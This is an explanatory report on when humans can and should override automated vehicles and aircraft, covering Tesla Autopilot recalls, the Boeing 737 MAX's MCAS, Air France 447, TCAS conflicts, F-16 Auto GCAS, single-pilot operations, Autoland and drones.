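An Uber operator was a trained employee working on a set route. Tesla owners do a similar job when they use Autopilot, on any road where they can switch it on. In August 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, began investigating Autopilot after 11 crashes at scenes where emergency vehicles, flares or cones should have warned the driver. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, the investigation covered about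 765,000 cars.

*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) reports that NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a role. A driver who reads messages while Autopilot steers breaks the rules, but a manufacturer that can foresee this may still have to design against it.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, conceding that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", though it did not accept NHTSA's analysis. The remedy was a software update that made visual alerts more prominent, added checks when a driver switched on the steering function, and switched that function off if the driver ignored warnings. Carrier Management (2024) reported that drivers would lose access for a week after significant misuse.

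By April 2024, NHTSA doubted that Tesla's Autopilot recall update was adequate and had opened a new inquiry into it. It had identified 20 crashes of updated cars, and Tesla had said that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Without the distance driven before and after the update, 20 crashes among two million cars cannot show whether it made driving safer. NHTSA's own tests are better evidence. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that when testers obscured the camera that watches the driver, they found no difference between updated and original cars in when the warnings began.

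NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 cars as updated, or 98.8% of those recalled, but does not show whether the software changed what drivers do. The inquiry may still be open, since Digital Trends' timeline, which runs to October 2026, includes its start but no result.

NHTSA has turned to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a more capable Tesla system that also requires constant supervision. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ Faces Another Federal Safety Probe* (2025) describes 58 incidents in which cars using it broke traffic laws, some by running red lights or driving the wrong way. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla, NHTSA asked about the warnings drivers get of what the system is about to do. A driver who gets no warning until the car fails to slow for a red light has little chance of stopping it in time.

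Another investigation, of more than three million cars, is examining whether the system detects poor visibility and warns the driver. It followed nine incidents that injured two people and killed one, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode*. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes three further deadly crashes in which one of the two systems was reportedly engaged. Redactions in the federal records make it difficult for outsiders to tell whether an engaged system caused a crash.

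On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove past cones and flares on a closed Californian motorway and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving engaged. Investigators had not confirmed that the system was on. If he was right, the car failed to respond to the closure, and its driver monitoring failed to deal with a sleeping driver.

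### Watching the driver and sharing the wheel

Driver-attention monitors measure signs of attention, and drivers can learn to produce those signs without paying attention. In the Volvo study, some drivers did other things while still satisfying the car's reminders. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, blamed the way people learn, saying that drivers trained to think attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds will do that.

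A camera that tracks the driver's eyes is harder to fool, though a covered lens or poor light can defeat it. Tesla's owner's manual says that its camera-based monitoring also does not work when sunglasses or a hat hide the eyes. In July 2026, somebody filmed a Tesla driver in large sunglasses, apparently asleep at about 100 km/h with two children in the car. Digital Trends also mentions owners who fooled the camera with plastic doll heads.

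IIHS gives its best rating for safeguards only to systems that watch both eyes and hands, use several kinds of escalating alert, and switch off features when the driver unfastens the seat belt. *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* found that no system did well on every requirement, but at least one system did well on each requirement. The Tesla software it tested was older than the recall. A good rating shows that a car has sensible safeguards, but its drivers may still crash as often as others.

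Sharing the steering gives drivers something to do. In the IIHS survey, owners whose cars let them steer without switching off the lane centring were 40% to 48% less likely than the others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. This fits Bainbridge's argument, because a driver who makes small corrections keeps some practice and some sense of how the car is moving. But the owners reported what they would do, and people who want to hold the wheel may have chosen cars that let them. Drivers with their hands on the wheel also may not be watching the road.

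Neither remedy has been shown to make supervising a car safer than driving it. PropertyCasualty360's *Most partially automated vehicles lack proper safeguards, IIHS reports* (2024) quotes Harkey as saying of partial automation that there is "little evidence it makes driving safer". The evidence is much stronger for the reverse arrangement, in which a human drives and the machine intervenes. IIHS's *Advanced driver assistance* cites a study in which collision warnings alone reduced rear-end crashes by 27%, while warnings combined with automatic braking halved them. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the car braking without waiting for the driver. Automatic braking has an easier task than a human supervisor because it has to detect only a few kinds of danger and isn't affected by boredom.

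### When an override prevents more crashes than it causes

The balance between the errors a human catches and those she introduces, set out at the beginning of the report, can also be expressed in crashes per distance, so that it can be compared with records from real fleets. The override then makes travel safer only when

*f* × *c* > *w* × *q*.

Here *f* is the number of crashes the car would cause per million kilometres if nobody stepped in, *c* is the share of those crashes that the human prevents, *w* is the number of wrongful overrides per million kilometres, and *q* is the chance that a wrongful override causes a crash. The figures in the two cases below are invented for illustration.

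| | Less reliable car | More reliable car |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous failures per million km, *f* | 10 | 1 |
| Share the human catches, *c* | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Wrongful overrides per million km, *w* | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that one causes a crash, *q* | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Crashes prevented, *f* × *c* | 6 | 0.4 |
| Crashes caused, *w* × *q* | 1 | 1 |
| Total crashes without an override | 10 | 1 |
| Total crashes with an override | 5 | 1.6 |

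The override halves the number of crashes in the first car but raises it by 60% in the second. Even a person who caught every failure in the second car would prevent one crash and cause another, so better supervision could not make the override reduce crashes there. The second car is still much safer than the first, with or without an override.

The driver catches a smaller share of the second car's failures because it fails less often and gives her less reason to watch. Someone who drives 15,000 kilometres a year would meet a dangerous failure about once in seven years in the first car and once in 67 years in the second. Watching more closely may not help much, since a nervous supervisor who catches more failures probably also intervenes more often when the car is right.

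Designers can make the override worthwhile in the second car by reducing the harm that wrongful overrides do. With the same *f* and *c*, the override breaks even if *q*, the chance of a crash after a wrongful override, falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The United Nations rules that let a car ignore a brief knock of the wheel reduce *w*, and those that let it block a swerve into another vehicle reduce *q*. But if the car mistakenly blocks correct inputs, *c* falls too.

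The simple formula also leaves out how serious each crash is. Before the Tempe crash, an Uber operator took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle that had entered the test car's lane, and hit a parked car instead. The override may have prevented a far worse crash.

Supervised test drives can provide some of the numbers. Uber asked its operators to mark whether they had taken over because of a potential hazard or only because the car was behaving oddly. Engineers could replay the hazardous cases in simulation, without the human, to estimate how many would have ended in a crash. That would approximate *f* × *c*, and the crashes that operators failed to prevent would be the remaining failures. Engineers could estimate *w* × *q* by counting the crashes that wrongful takeovers caused and dividing by the distance driven. Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents in automated driving between September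 2016 and the Tempe crash, and the collision with the parked car was the only one that the NTSB attributes to an operator's takeover.

Numbers from test fleets may not apply to private owners, who have no employer checking on them and may be slower to intervene. Crash investigations can't supply the missing data, because they start with failures that drivers missed, and a driver who brakes in time usually leaves no public record. Manufacturers have the relevant data, but their claims are hard to check. In 2026, Senator Markey's office questioned the evidence behind Tesla's claim of "85% less crashes". Full Self-Driving (Supervised) always has a human at the wheel, so even a reliable figure would describe the car and driver together and would not show how many crashes the driver prevented or caused.

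## Whether the pilot or the flight computer has the last word

Airline pilots are better placed than drivers to supervise automation. They train for failures, work in pairs, and at cruising altitude often have minutes to sort out a problem. Yet aircraft makers disagree about whether software should be able to block a pilot's command. People have died both when software kept counteracting the pilots' inputs and when it suddenly disengaged and left them to fly manually.

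### Hard limits and soft limits

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers convert the pilot's stick movements into electrical signals to the moving surfaces on the wings and tail. Software can therefore limit a command before the surfaces move. According to Airbus (2023), the A320's fly-by-wire controls extended flight envelope protection to all the critical limits in 1988, and this protection has been standard on every Airbus aircraft programme since.

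BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the French investigators' account of the loss of an Air France A330, explains that the aircraft's computers normally apply a set of rules called normal law. These rules limit pitch, bank and speed. They also limit the load factor, which is the lift as a multiple of the aircraft's weight, and the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. In normal law, a pilot can hold the stick fully back without stalling the A330, though it will descend if the engines lack the power to keep it level.

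Boeing's fly-by-wire airliners, starting with the 777, have soft limits instead. The controls become heavier and warnings sound as the pilot nears a limit, but she can push through it in an emergency, as Airways explains. Aviation Today (1999) reports that Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot who worked for the Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, granted that a load above 3.8 g might damage an aircraft but pointed out that hitting a mountain would damage it more. Pilots like him wanted to be able to exceed 2.5 g.

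Some arithmetic shows how much that would gain them. An aircraft that pulls up from level flight with a load factor of *n* rises, in *t* seconds, by roughly

height = ½ × (*n* − 1) × *g* × *t*².

An aircraft pulling up from level flight gains about 66 metres in three seconds at 2.5 g and 124 metres at 3.8 g. The extra 58 metres could clear a ridge. But lift grows with the square of speed, so an aircraft that stalls at 150 knots in level flight needs at least 292 knots to pull 3.8 g. Below 237 knots it would stall before reaching 2.5 g. A soft load limit, which the pilot can exceed, therefore offers little extra near an airport, where aircraft fly slowly and close to the ground. A hard limit on the angle of attack helps more there, because the pilot can pull the stick fully back at once without judging how close the aircraft is to a stall.

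Critics of hard limits also cite a China Airlines 747 that fell into a near-vertical dive in 1985. Its crew damaged the tail while pulling out, but survived. A load limit might have left them unable to recover, though a bank limit would probably have prevented the roll that led to the dive. An American safety programme recommends that new aircraft have protection against excessive bank and low speed, with either hard or soft limits, according to SKYbrary's *SE040*.

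### MCAS and the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX has a conventional control column and no hard limits, yet its software could move the tail against the pilots' wishes. Boeing had fitted larger engines further forward than on the previous model, which made the column feel lighter than the rules allow in some unusual manoeuvres, such as those close to a stall. Boeing corrected this with the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator's review of the aircraft, describes the system in detail.

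MCAS worked only when the pilots were flying manually with the flaps up. If the angle of attack passed a threshold, it turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, by up to 2.5 degrees at low speed, so a full command took just over nine seconds. The column would then feel heavier as the pilot pulled it back.

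The original MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor. On Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and killed 189 people, that sensor was a replacement that a repair shop had calibrated wrongly. MCAS therefore pushed the nose down when the angle was normal. A pilot could counter it with the electric trim switch on the control wheel, but releasing the switch reset MCAS, which could push the nose down again five seconds later.

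Each MCAS command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, regardless of where it already was. If a pilot undid 1.5 of every 2.5 degrees, the stabiliser would be 3 degrees out of position after three rounds. Eventually the pilots could not hold the nose up with the column, which moves only the elevators, smaller surfaces at the back of the stabiliser. Pulling the column back would normally have stopped nose-down trim, but MCAS bypassed that cutout because it was designed to act while a pilot was pulling.

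The crew still had an override, two switches on the centre console that disconnect the stabiliser's motor. The crew of the aircraft's previous flight had used them and landed safely. The FAA took this as a sign that an average crew could work out the failure with existing procedures. On 7 November it ordered airlines to use a revised procedure. Four months later, on 10 March 2019, another 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed after the same kind of failure and killed 157 people.

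The Ethiopian crash is strong evidence against relying on such an override, even after crews have been warned. Boeing followed FAA guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, but the Lion Air pilots took longer. They were also dealing with several other alarms set off by the faulty sensor. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) notes that the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including the reliance on one sensor. They found that Boeing's design alone would not have caused the crash.

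The FAA approved changes to MCAS and its alerts and let the Boeing 737 MAX fly again in November 2020, before Ethiopia's investigators had published their final report.

| | Original design | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack readings | MCAS used one sensor | It compares two, and shuts down for the rest of the flight if they stay more than 5.5 degrees apart |
| Repeated commands | It could act again five seconds after the pilot released the trim switch | It acts once each time the angle of attack becomes high |
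| Total movement | Repeated commands added up without a limit | It stops while the pilots can still hold the aircraft level with the column alone |
| Warning that the sensors disagree | It worked only if the airline had chosen an optional gauge | It works on every aircraft |

Pulling the control column back still does not switch MCAS off, but the pilot can now counteract MCAS with the column because the system can no longer move the stabiliser too far. A pilot who fails to identify the fault can therefore keep control by pulling back, as she would anyway, whereas before she had to find the right switches in time. For the stabiliser system in general, the FAA required that safe flight after any foreseeable failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure.

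### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447, an A330 with 228 people on board, was crossing the Atlantic at night. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were flying. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and at 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected because the readings disagreed. The flight controls also changed from normal law, which protects against stalls, to alternate law, which only warns of them. The engines were working normally, and the control surfaces still followed the pilots' commands.

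The co-pilot at the controls moved the stick sideways almost from stop to stop and pulled it back, which raised the nose to 11 degrees in ten seconds. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000 and lost speed. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound continuously, and the co-pilot kept pulling. Neither pilot mentioned the warning in the 54 seconds it lasted. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half into the emergency, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

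The pilots had far more time than the ten seconds a Level 3 car must give its driver to take over. BEA found that surprise and confusion took up the first minute, and by then the aircraft had left its safe range of flight. The co-pilots had never practised manual flying or the procedure for unreliable airspeed at high altitude. As Bainbridge had warned, automation left them with the hardest part of the job but without the practice they needed for it. The cockpit displayed no explicit message that the speed readings disagreed, and the investigators thought the pilots might have mistaken the shaking caused by the stall for a sign that they were flying too fast.

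The design of the stall warning made recovery harder. When all the measured speeds fell below 60 knots, the software treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the warning stopped, although the aircraft was deep in a stall. When the co-pilot later pushed the stick forward, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. A pilot could easily have concluded that pushing forward was a mistake.

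It was also unclear which pilot had control. The other co-pilot announced that he was taking over and gave his stick priority, but his colleague took priority back almost at once without saying so. Near the end, both moved their sticks at the same time. A crew's ability to override the computer therefore depends on the pilots agreeing about who is flying.

MCAS kept acting on a bad reading, while the A330's software withdrew its protection when the readings disagreed. Neither response is safe in every case, but withdrawing automation is much less dangerous when the pilots' remaining task is easy. When the redesigned MCAS shuts down because its sensors disagree, the aircraft feels different only in rare manoeuvres. The A330's pilots, by contrast, had to fly manually at high altitude, at night and with false speeds on their displays.

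Another answer is to keep more of the protections when systems fail. Airbus (2023) reports that since 2020 it has made more alerts and protections available in alternate law across its fly-by-wire aircraft. It also points to other sources that could provide a speed reference when the usual ones fail. These changes address the sudden loss of protection, but a failure can still remove the protections that remain.

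### Germanwings 9525

Flight envelope protection does not stop a pilot who means to crash. On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525, an Airbus A320, waited until he was alone in the cockpit, set the autopilot to descend into the French Alps and kept the cockpit door locked. The BEA found that he had practised the settings on the previous flight. The autopilot stayed on until impact, and the aircraft responded to his settings. The protection software had nothing to correct because a steady descent is a normal manoeuvre, even towards a mountain.

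Others on the aircraft had time to act but no way to do so. BEA's *D-AIPX Final Report Presentation* (2016) shows that somebody began knocking on the cockpit door more than five and a half minutes before the crash, and that the first of five violent blows came a minute and a half before it. Warnings that the ground was close sounded for the last 25 seconds, and the only person who could respond ignored them.

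Airlines strengthened cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001 so that nobody could force their way in, and the French investigators did not recommend changing them. According to FlightGlobal, the investigators judged an attack from the cabin to be a greater risk than a pilot locking out a colleague, and thought no door system could protect against both. They also did not recommend requiring two people in the cockpit at all times, according to Euronews (2016), although the European Aviation Safety Agency had advised it and many European airlines were already doing it.

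The crash also renewed interest in letting software or people on the ground take over from a pilot. Control from the ground has the same problem as the door, because a link that can overrule a murderous pilot can also overrule a good one. An attacker who gained access to the link could crash an aircraft without boarding it. The link could also fail when it was needed.

Software that only stopped an aircraft from flying into the ground would be harder to abuse. But if pilots could cancel it, so could a pilot who wanted to crash. If they could not, a false sensor reading could leave a crew fighting the software, as the 737 MAX pilots had to. Sensor faults are far more common than pilots who crash on purpose, so a system without an override would have to be extremely reliable to save more people than it killed. Requiring two people to agree before cancelling it would stop a pilot acting alone,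 but would also stop one whose colleague had collapsed, and it would not suit single-pilot aircraft.

### Überlingen and the rule that settles a conflict

On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo jet flying from Bergamo to Brussels were on crossing paths at about 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Both had a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which detects a nearby aircraft and coordinates its commands with the other aircraft's system so that one crew climbs and the other descends. The controller noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend at about the same time as its TCAS issued a command to climb.

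The cockpit conversation, recorded in an appendix to the report by the German accident investigators (BFU), shows the Tupolev crew's confusion. One person pointed out that the collision avoidance system (TCAS) was instructing them to climb, and another answered that the controller was guiding them down. They descended, as did the Boeing, whose crew obeyed TCAS. Eight seconds before the collision, the Tupolev's TCAS commanded a faster climb, according to the BFU appendices. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board died.

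Either source of instructions could have kept the aircraft apart. The table simplifies the choices the two crews had.

| | Boeing obeys TCAS and descends | Boeing stays level, as cleared by the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Tupolev obeys TCAS and climbs | They move apart | Tupolev passes above |
| Tupolev obeys the controller and descends | Both descend and may collide | Tupolev passes below |

One crew's good judgment is not enough to avoid the dangerous combination, which also depends on what the other crew does. The two crews needed a clear common rule about which instruction to obey, but they did not have one. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the German investigators found the international regulations ambiguous, which had led national regulators and manufacturers to interpret them differently.

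The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets worldwide standards, now ranks the TCAS command above the controller's instruction, according to Code7700, a pilot's website. This ranking makes sense because TCAS coordinates the two aircraft directly, whereas a controller may not know what it has commanded until a crew reports it.

The rule that pilots obey TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, is aviation's closest equivalent to the agreed rules proposed for self-driving cars. It works better than a rule requiring cars to sacrifice their passengers, because pilots have no reason to break it. A pilot who ignores TCAS while the other crew obeys it endangers her own aircraft too. Economists call this kind of situation a coordination problem, and once people know the rule, they mostly need to trust that others will follow it.

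Crews can still break the rule under pressure. On 10 June 2011, a Germanwings A319 and another aircraft came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles (1.1 kilometres) horizontally of each other near Bern. According to Squawk7777 (2013), a contributor to a pilots' forum, Swiss investigators found that a controller's clearance had brought the two together, and that one crew had obeyed TCAS at first but then followed the controller. A controller's confident instruction can be hard to ignore, even for pilots who know that TCAS has priority.

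### The F-16 that pulls up by itself

TCAS leaves the flying to the pilots on most aircraft, but the American F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control and pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. The US Air Force began fitting it in September 2014, mainly because fighter pilots often fly undamaged aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for 26% of F-16 losses and 75% of pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), a report from the Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system.

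Auto GCAS needs no action from the pilot, so it works when she is distracted or unconscious. Edwards Air Force Base describes a trainee from an allied country who blacked out under high g-forces and survived because the system recovered his aircraft. Defence Blog notes that a conscious pilot can override the system, so she has the last word whenever she is able to use it. The same arrangement would not have stopped the Germanwings co-pilot, who was conscious and could have overridden it.

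The main difficulty is timing, because pilots dive towards the ground on purpose in low-level attacks, and a system that pulled up early would ruin many attacks that were going well. Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter units, lists as a design rule that the system should activate only when a collision would otherwise happen. The system's first save pulled a pilot out of a steep strafing attack at what a programme manager called "the very last possible second", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

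An automatic system can wait that long only because no human has to react. A fighter diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second loses about 135 metres while levelling out at 5 g, so the system can start pulling up a little above that height. A warning for a pilot who takes two seconds to respond would have to sound 200 metres higher, since the aircraft drops 100 metres every second. Pilots regularly pass through those 200 metres on purpose, so they would hear many needless warnings. An automatic recovery can therefore interfere less with a competent pilot than an alarm does.

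Auto GCAS's designers had an easier problem than those who write software for cars, because the ground does not move and pulling up is nearly always the right way to avoid it. Uber's test car also delayed its response to avoid false alarms, but it needed its operator to act during the delay, whereas Auto GCAS can still complete the whole manoeuvre by itself after waiting.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* page credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* page credits it with 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. DefenceTalk reported an early forecast that it would save 14 aircraft and 10 people over the F-16's remaining life, so it has already saved more people than its developers expected. These counts come from the organisations that built the system, and some of the pilots might have pulled up in time without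 help. But some were unconscious, and there is little doubt that the system saved them. It has also been on the F-35 since 2019.

A plausible reason pilots came to trust the system is that it rarely activates when it isn't needed. They can compare its actions with what they were about to do, and they have little to object to if it intervenes only when they were about to die. Nearly all the drivers in the Bosch simulator study likewise wanted a car that would overrule them to prevent a crash. But the number of aircraft saved does not measure trust, and fighter pilots may accept the system partly because they can cancel it.

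### What the law lets a pilot override

In the United States, the pilot in command has final authority over the operation of the aircraft and may break any flight rule as far as an emergency requires. She may also depart from a controller's clearance to follow a TCAS command. But an A320 captain with this legal authority still cannot bank beyond the limit that the flight computers enforce in normal law.

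One design rule the FAA applied to the 737 MAX redesign covers systems that stabilise an aircraft automatically. It required that pilots be able to counter a failure without exceptional skill or strength, either by switching the system off or by moving the controls in the usual way. The crews in both MAX crashes had switches that would have disconnected the stabiliser's motor. An aircraft can therefore have a legally adequate override and still crash because the crew does not use it in time. The FAA's condition that safety must not depend on the crew's speed is stricter, since the aircraft must remain safe even if the pilots are slow.

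## Aircraft with one pilot, a remote pilot or no pilot

An airliner's second pilot also serves as an override, who can correct the pilot flying if they set the wrong altitude or take over if they faint. Manufacturers have proposed letting the second pilot sleep during part of a long flight. Other aircraft already fly with a single pilot, with a pilot on the ground, or with nobody on board who could fly them.

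### One pilot awake during the cruise

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) requires two pilots at the controls of every commercial jet and of any other airliner with more than nine passenger seats. On very long flights, airlines carry extra pilots so that the crew can take turns resting. Extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO) would require only two pilots on these flights. Both would work during take-off and landing, but in the cruise one would sleep while the other flew alone with the autopilot on. In single-pilot operations, one pilot would handle the whole flight.

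Pilots on two-person crews may already nap for up to 45 minutes, and should then wait 20 minutes before taking the controls. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), written for EASA, examined a version of eMCO in which the resting pilot would leave the flight deck for 150 minutes, including time to wake up and catch up. The researchers used a survey of European pilots and two simulator experiments to assess whether this could be as safe as keeping both pilots at work. One experiment, in an A320, studied fatigue, boredom and grogginess after waking, and the other, in an A350, studied normal flight and failures.

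The A320 pilots rated their workload when flying alone as comfortable or lower. But they were bored, and 80% of the crews reported high levels of fatigue. Several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. In the survey, many pilots reported dozing off on ordinary flights too, but there a colleague beside them may notice.

In the A350 simulator, a lone pilot dealing with a medical emergency in the cabin made a mistake in choosing a diversion airport. Nobody corrected it until the other pilot came back and they reviewed the decision together. A single case cannot show how often this would happen, but a second pilot is there to catch this kind of mistake.

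The most reassuring result was that crews in the A320 simulator handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a rest period. However, the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started, so the experiment did not test how crews perform when the fire wakes him. It also had few participants. Earlier research suggests that grogginess can last up to 35 minutes, while Air France 447 hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after its autopilot disconnected.

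A rule barring pilots from making decisions for a fixed time after waking would not help much. Most of the A350 participants found such a rule hard to follow, and some thought it unrealistic to expect a captain to stay out of an emergency on his own aircraft. Letting pilots decide when they are ready is not safe either, because people who have just woken judge their own fitness badly.

A sudden loss of cabin pressure would leave even less time. At 35,000 feet, a person typically becomes unable to act after 15 to 30 seconds. The sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on a mask within that time.

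A lone pilot might also collapse. In a 1971 simulation that Rutten and colleagues cite, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. If a cabin attendant looked in every 15 minutes instead, a collapse at a random moment would go unnoticed for seven and a half minutes on average. An airliner flying at 900 km/h covers about 110 kilometres in that time. Cargo flights often have no cabin attendants. Sensors could monitor the pilot continuously, but Rutten and colleagues found none that detects every kind of impairment, and they expect pilots to reject intrusive ones.

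The lone pilot would also have to stay strapped in for up to two and a half hours without a toilet break, slightly longer than healthy pilots usually go without one.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that eMCO is as safe as flying with two pilots at work. They did not conclude that it is more dangerous. The manufacturers had not supplied details of the systems meant to support a lone pilot, so the researchers could not assess them. It is reasonable to expect the manufacturers to supply the evidence, since they want to change an arrangement that already works well.

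### The manufacturers' case and the pilots' objections

Airbus and Dassault applied to EASA between 2019 and 2022, and hoped to see eMCO flights by 2027 or 2028, according to Travel Tomorrow. Airbus has argued that its new technology would let crews organise their time in the cockpit better. Supporters of smaller crews add that little happens during the cruise, that airlines are short of pilots, and that salaries and training are expensive, according to Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*. They also note that automation has replaced the navigator, radio operator and flight engineer that a 1950s airliner might have carried alongside its two pilots.

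The earlier removal of navigators from the cockpit supports removing the second pilot less than it seems to. Equipment could take over the navigator's job because it could work out where the aircraft was. The second pilot's job includes noticing when the first pilot is wrong, and Rutten and colleagues found no technology or procedure that makes up for losing that check. Software can compare the altitude a pilot enters with the one a controller assigned, but it cannot yet question a decision to divert as a colleague would.

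The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots' unions, objects that extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO) would take qualified safety professionals off the flight deck to extend the limits on how long a crew may work. It expects single-pilot airliners to follow. Research by Rutten and colleagues partly supports the ECA's view of the motive. They expected new equipment and training costs and saw no economic benefit unless regulators extended those limits, and they had no sign that regulators would.

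Doctors have also objected that the second pilot is a main safeguard against medical emergencies, so eMCO would require a new way of judging whether a pilot is healthy enough to fly (Simons, Maher and colleagues, 2025, *Aeromedical Concerns About Extended Minimum Crew Operations*). A lone pilot would also have long periods in which to crash the aircraft deliberately, as the Germanwings co-pilot did once his captain had left the cockpit.

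Business jets offer some evidence about flying alone. In September 2026 the FAA announced that it would stop letting single pilots fly certain Cessna Citation jets certified for two pilots. National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026) reports that these jets, when flown by one pilot, had accidents at about twice the rate of Citations certified under the rules for smaller aircraft. Both groups had one pilot, so the comparison does not show how much a second pilot helps. The FAA also found falsified records and improper checks, and it had refused or withdrawn 13 of 14 exemptions under one set of rules because the holders ignored its requests or broke the conditions. A regulator that allowed eMCO would likewise depend on airlines to keep to its conditions.

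EASA postponed its decision on smaller crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). After the research ended in June 2025, EASA said that the benefit of new cockpit technology would first have to be shown on flights with two working pilots. As of late 2026, the eMCO rulemaking project still exists and the two-pilot rule remains in place. According to FLYER, ECA considers the idea stalled for now.

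### A button that lands the aircraft

Many small aircraft carry only one person who can fly them. Garmin, an American maker of aircraft electronics, designed its Autoland system for passengers whose pilot has collapsed. The FAA first approved it in 2020, on a single-engine Piper.

A passenger can start Autoland by pressing a guarded button, or the system can start by itself, for example when the pilot does not respond to its prompts. It chooses an airport by comparing runway length, distance, fuel, weather and terrain, and flies there around high ground and storms. On the way, it sends an emergency code to air traffic control, announces by radio in a synthetic voice what it will do, and shows the passengers what is happening. It slows the aircraft, lands, brakes to a stop on the runway and shuts down the engine.

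A pilot who recovers can cancel all this by pressing the autopilot disconnect button. But a pilot who is short of oxygen often feels well and may switch off the system that is saving him.

Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a twin-engine Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure while flying from Aspen to an airport near Denver with two pilots and no passengers. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and Autoland activated automatically. The operator later said that the pilots were able to fly but chose to leave the system on. Its radio messages still reported that the pilot was incapacitated, because the system could not detect otherwise. The aircraft landed safely. The pilots could have overridden Autoland at any time, but it is easier to leave a machine in control when it is handling the aircraft well and there is time to watch it.

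### Drones and the lost link

The remote pilot of a small drone can usually intervene by flying it with the sticks on a controller or by interrupting an automatic flight with a simple command, such as to hover, return or land. Both methods depend on a radio link. Large military drones controlled by satellite may respond a second or more after the pilot moves the stick, so crews have often used a direct radio link near the runway for take-off and landing.

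When the control link fails, a drone follows instructions programmed earlier, so people control the rest of the flight mostly through choices made before take-off, unless the link comes back and the pilot takes over again. Many small drones hover for a few seconds, climb to a preset height, fly back to where they took off, and land. A drone 1.5 kilometres away that returns at 15 metres per second takes 100 seconds, plus the climb. If the pilot set the return height at 30 metres and a 40-metre building is in the way, the drone may hit it unless its sensors detect the building. Larger drones typically follow a route that the crew has agreed with air traffic control, and transmit a code that alerts controllers to the lost link.

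European and American rules for ordinary small drones both require the remote pilot to keep the drone in sight, below about 120 metres and clear of crewed aircraft. European rules also require her to break off a flight that becomes dangerous, and require most classes of drone built for this use to respond predictably to a lost link, either by recovering the link or by ending the flight in a way that reduces the danger to others. In the United States, the remote pilot must make sure before the flight that the drone will not pose an undue hazard if she loses control of it for any reason. She may break the rules as far as an emergency requires, as an airline captain may. She needs a waiver to be in charge of more than one drone at a time.

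Drone flights beyond the pilot's sight need special permission in both the United States and Europe. In August 2025 the FAA proposed standard rules for these flights that would move responsibility from an individual pilot towards the operating company. Staff would supervise highly automated drones and give them simple commands, without steering them by hand.

### Air taxis with no pilot on board

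EHang's EH216-S, a Chinese electric aircraft, carries two passengers and has no controls for them. China's aviation regulator approved the design in October 2023, the first approval for a pilotless passenger aircraft of this kind, and in March 2025 it certified two companies to operate the aircraft commercially. The EH216-S flies a planned route by itself while staff at a ground centre monitor it and can intervene.

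Wisk, an American company owned by Boeing, is developing a pilotless four-seat air taxi. It first flew a full-size prototype of its latest design in December 2025, while still seeking FAA approval to carry passengers. Wisk plans to have a supervisor on the ground oversee up to three aircraft at once and intervene by sending instructions, such as to divert.

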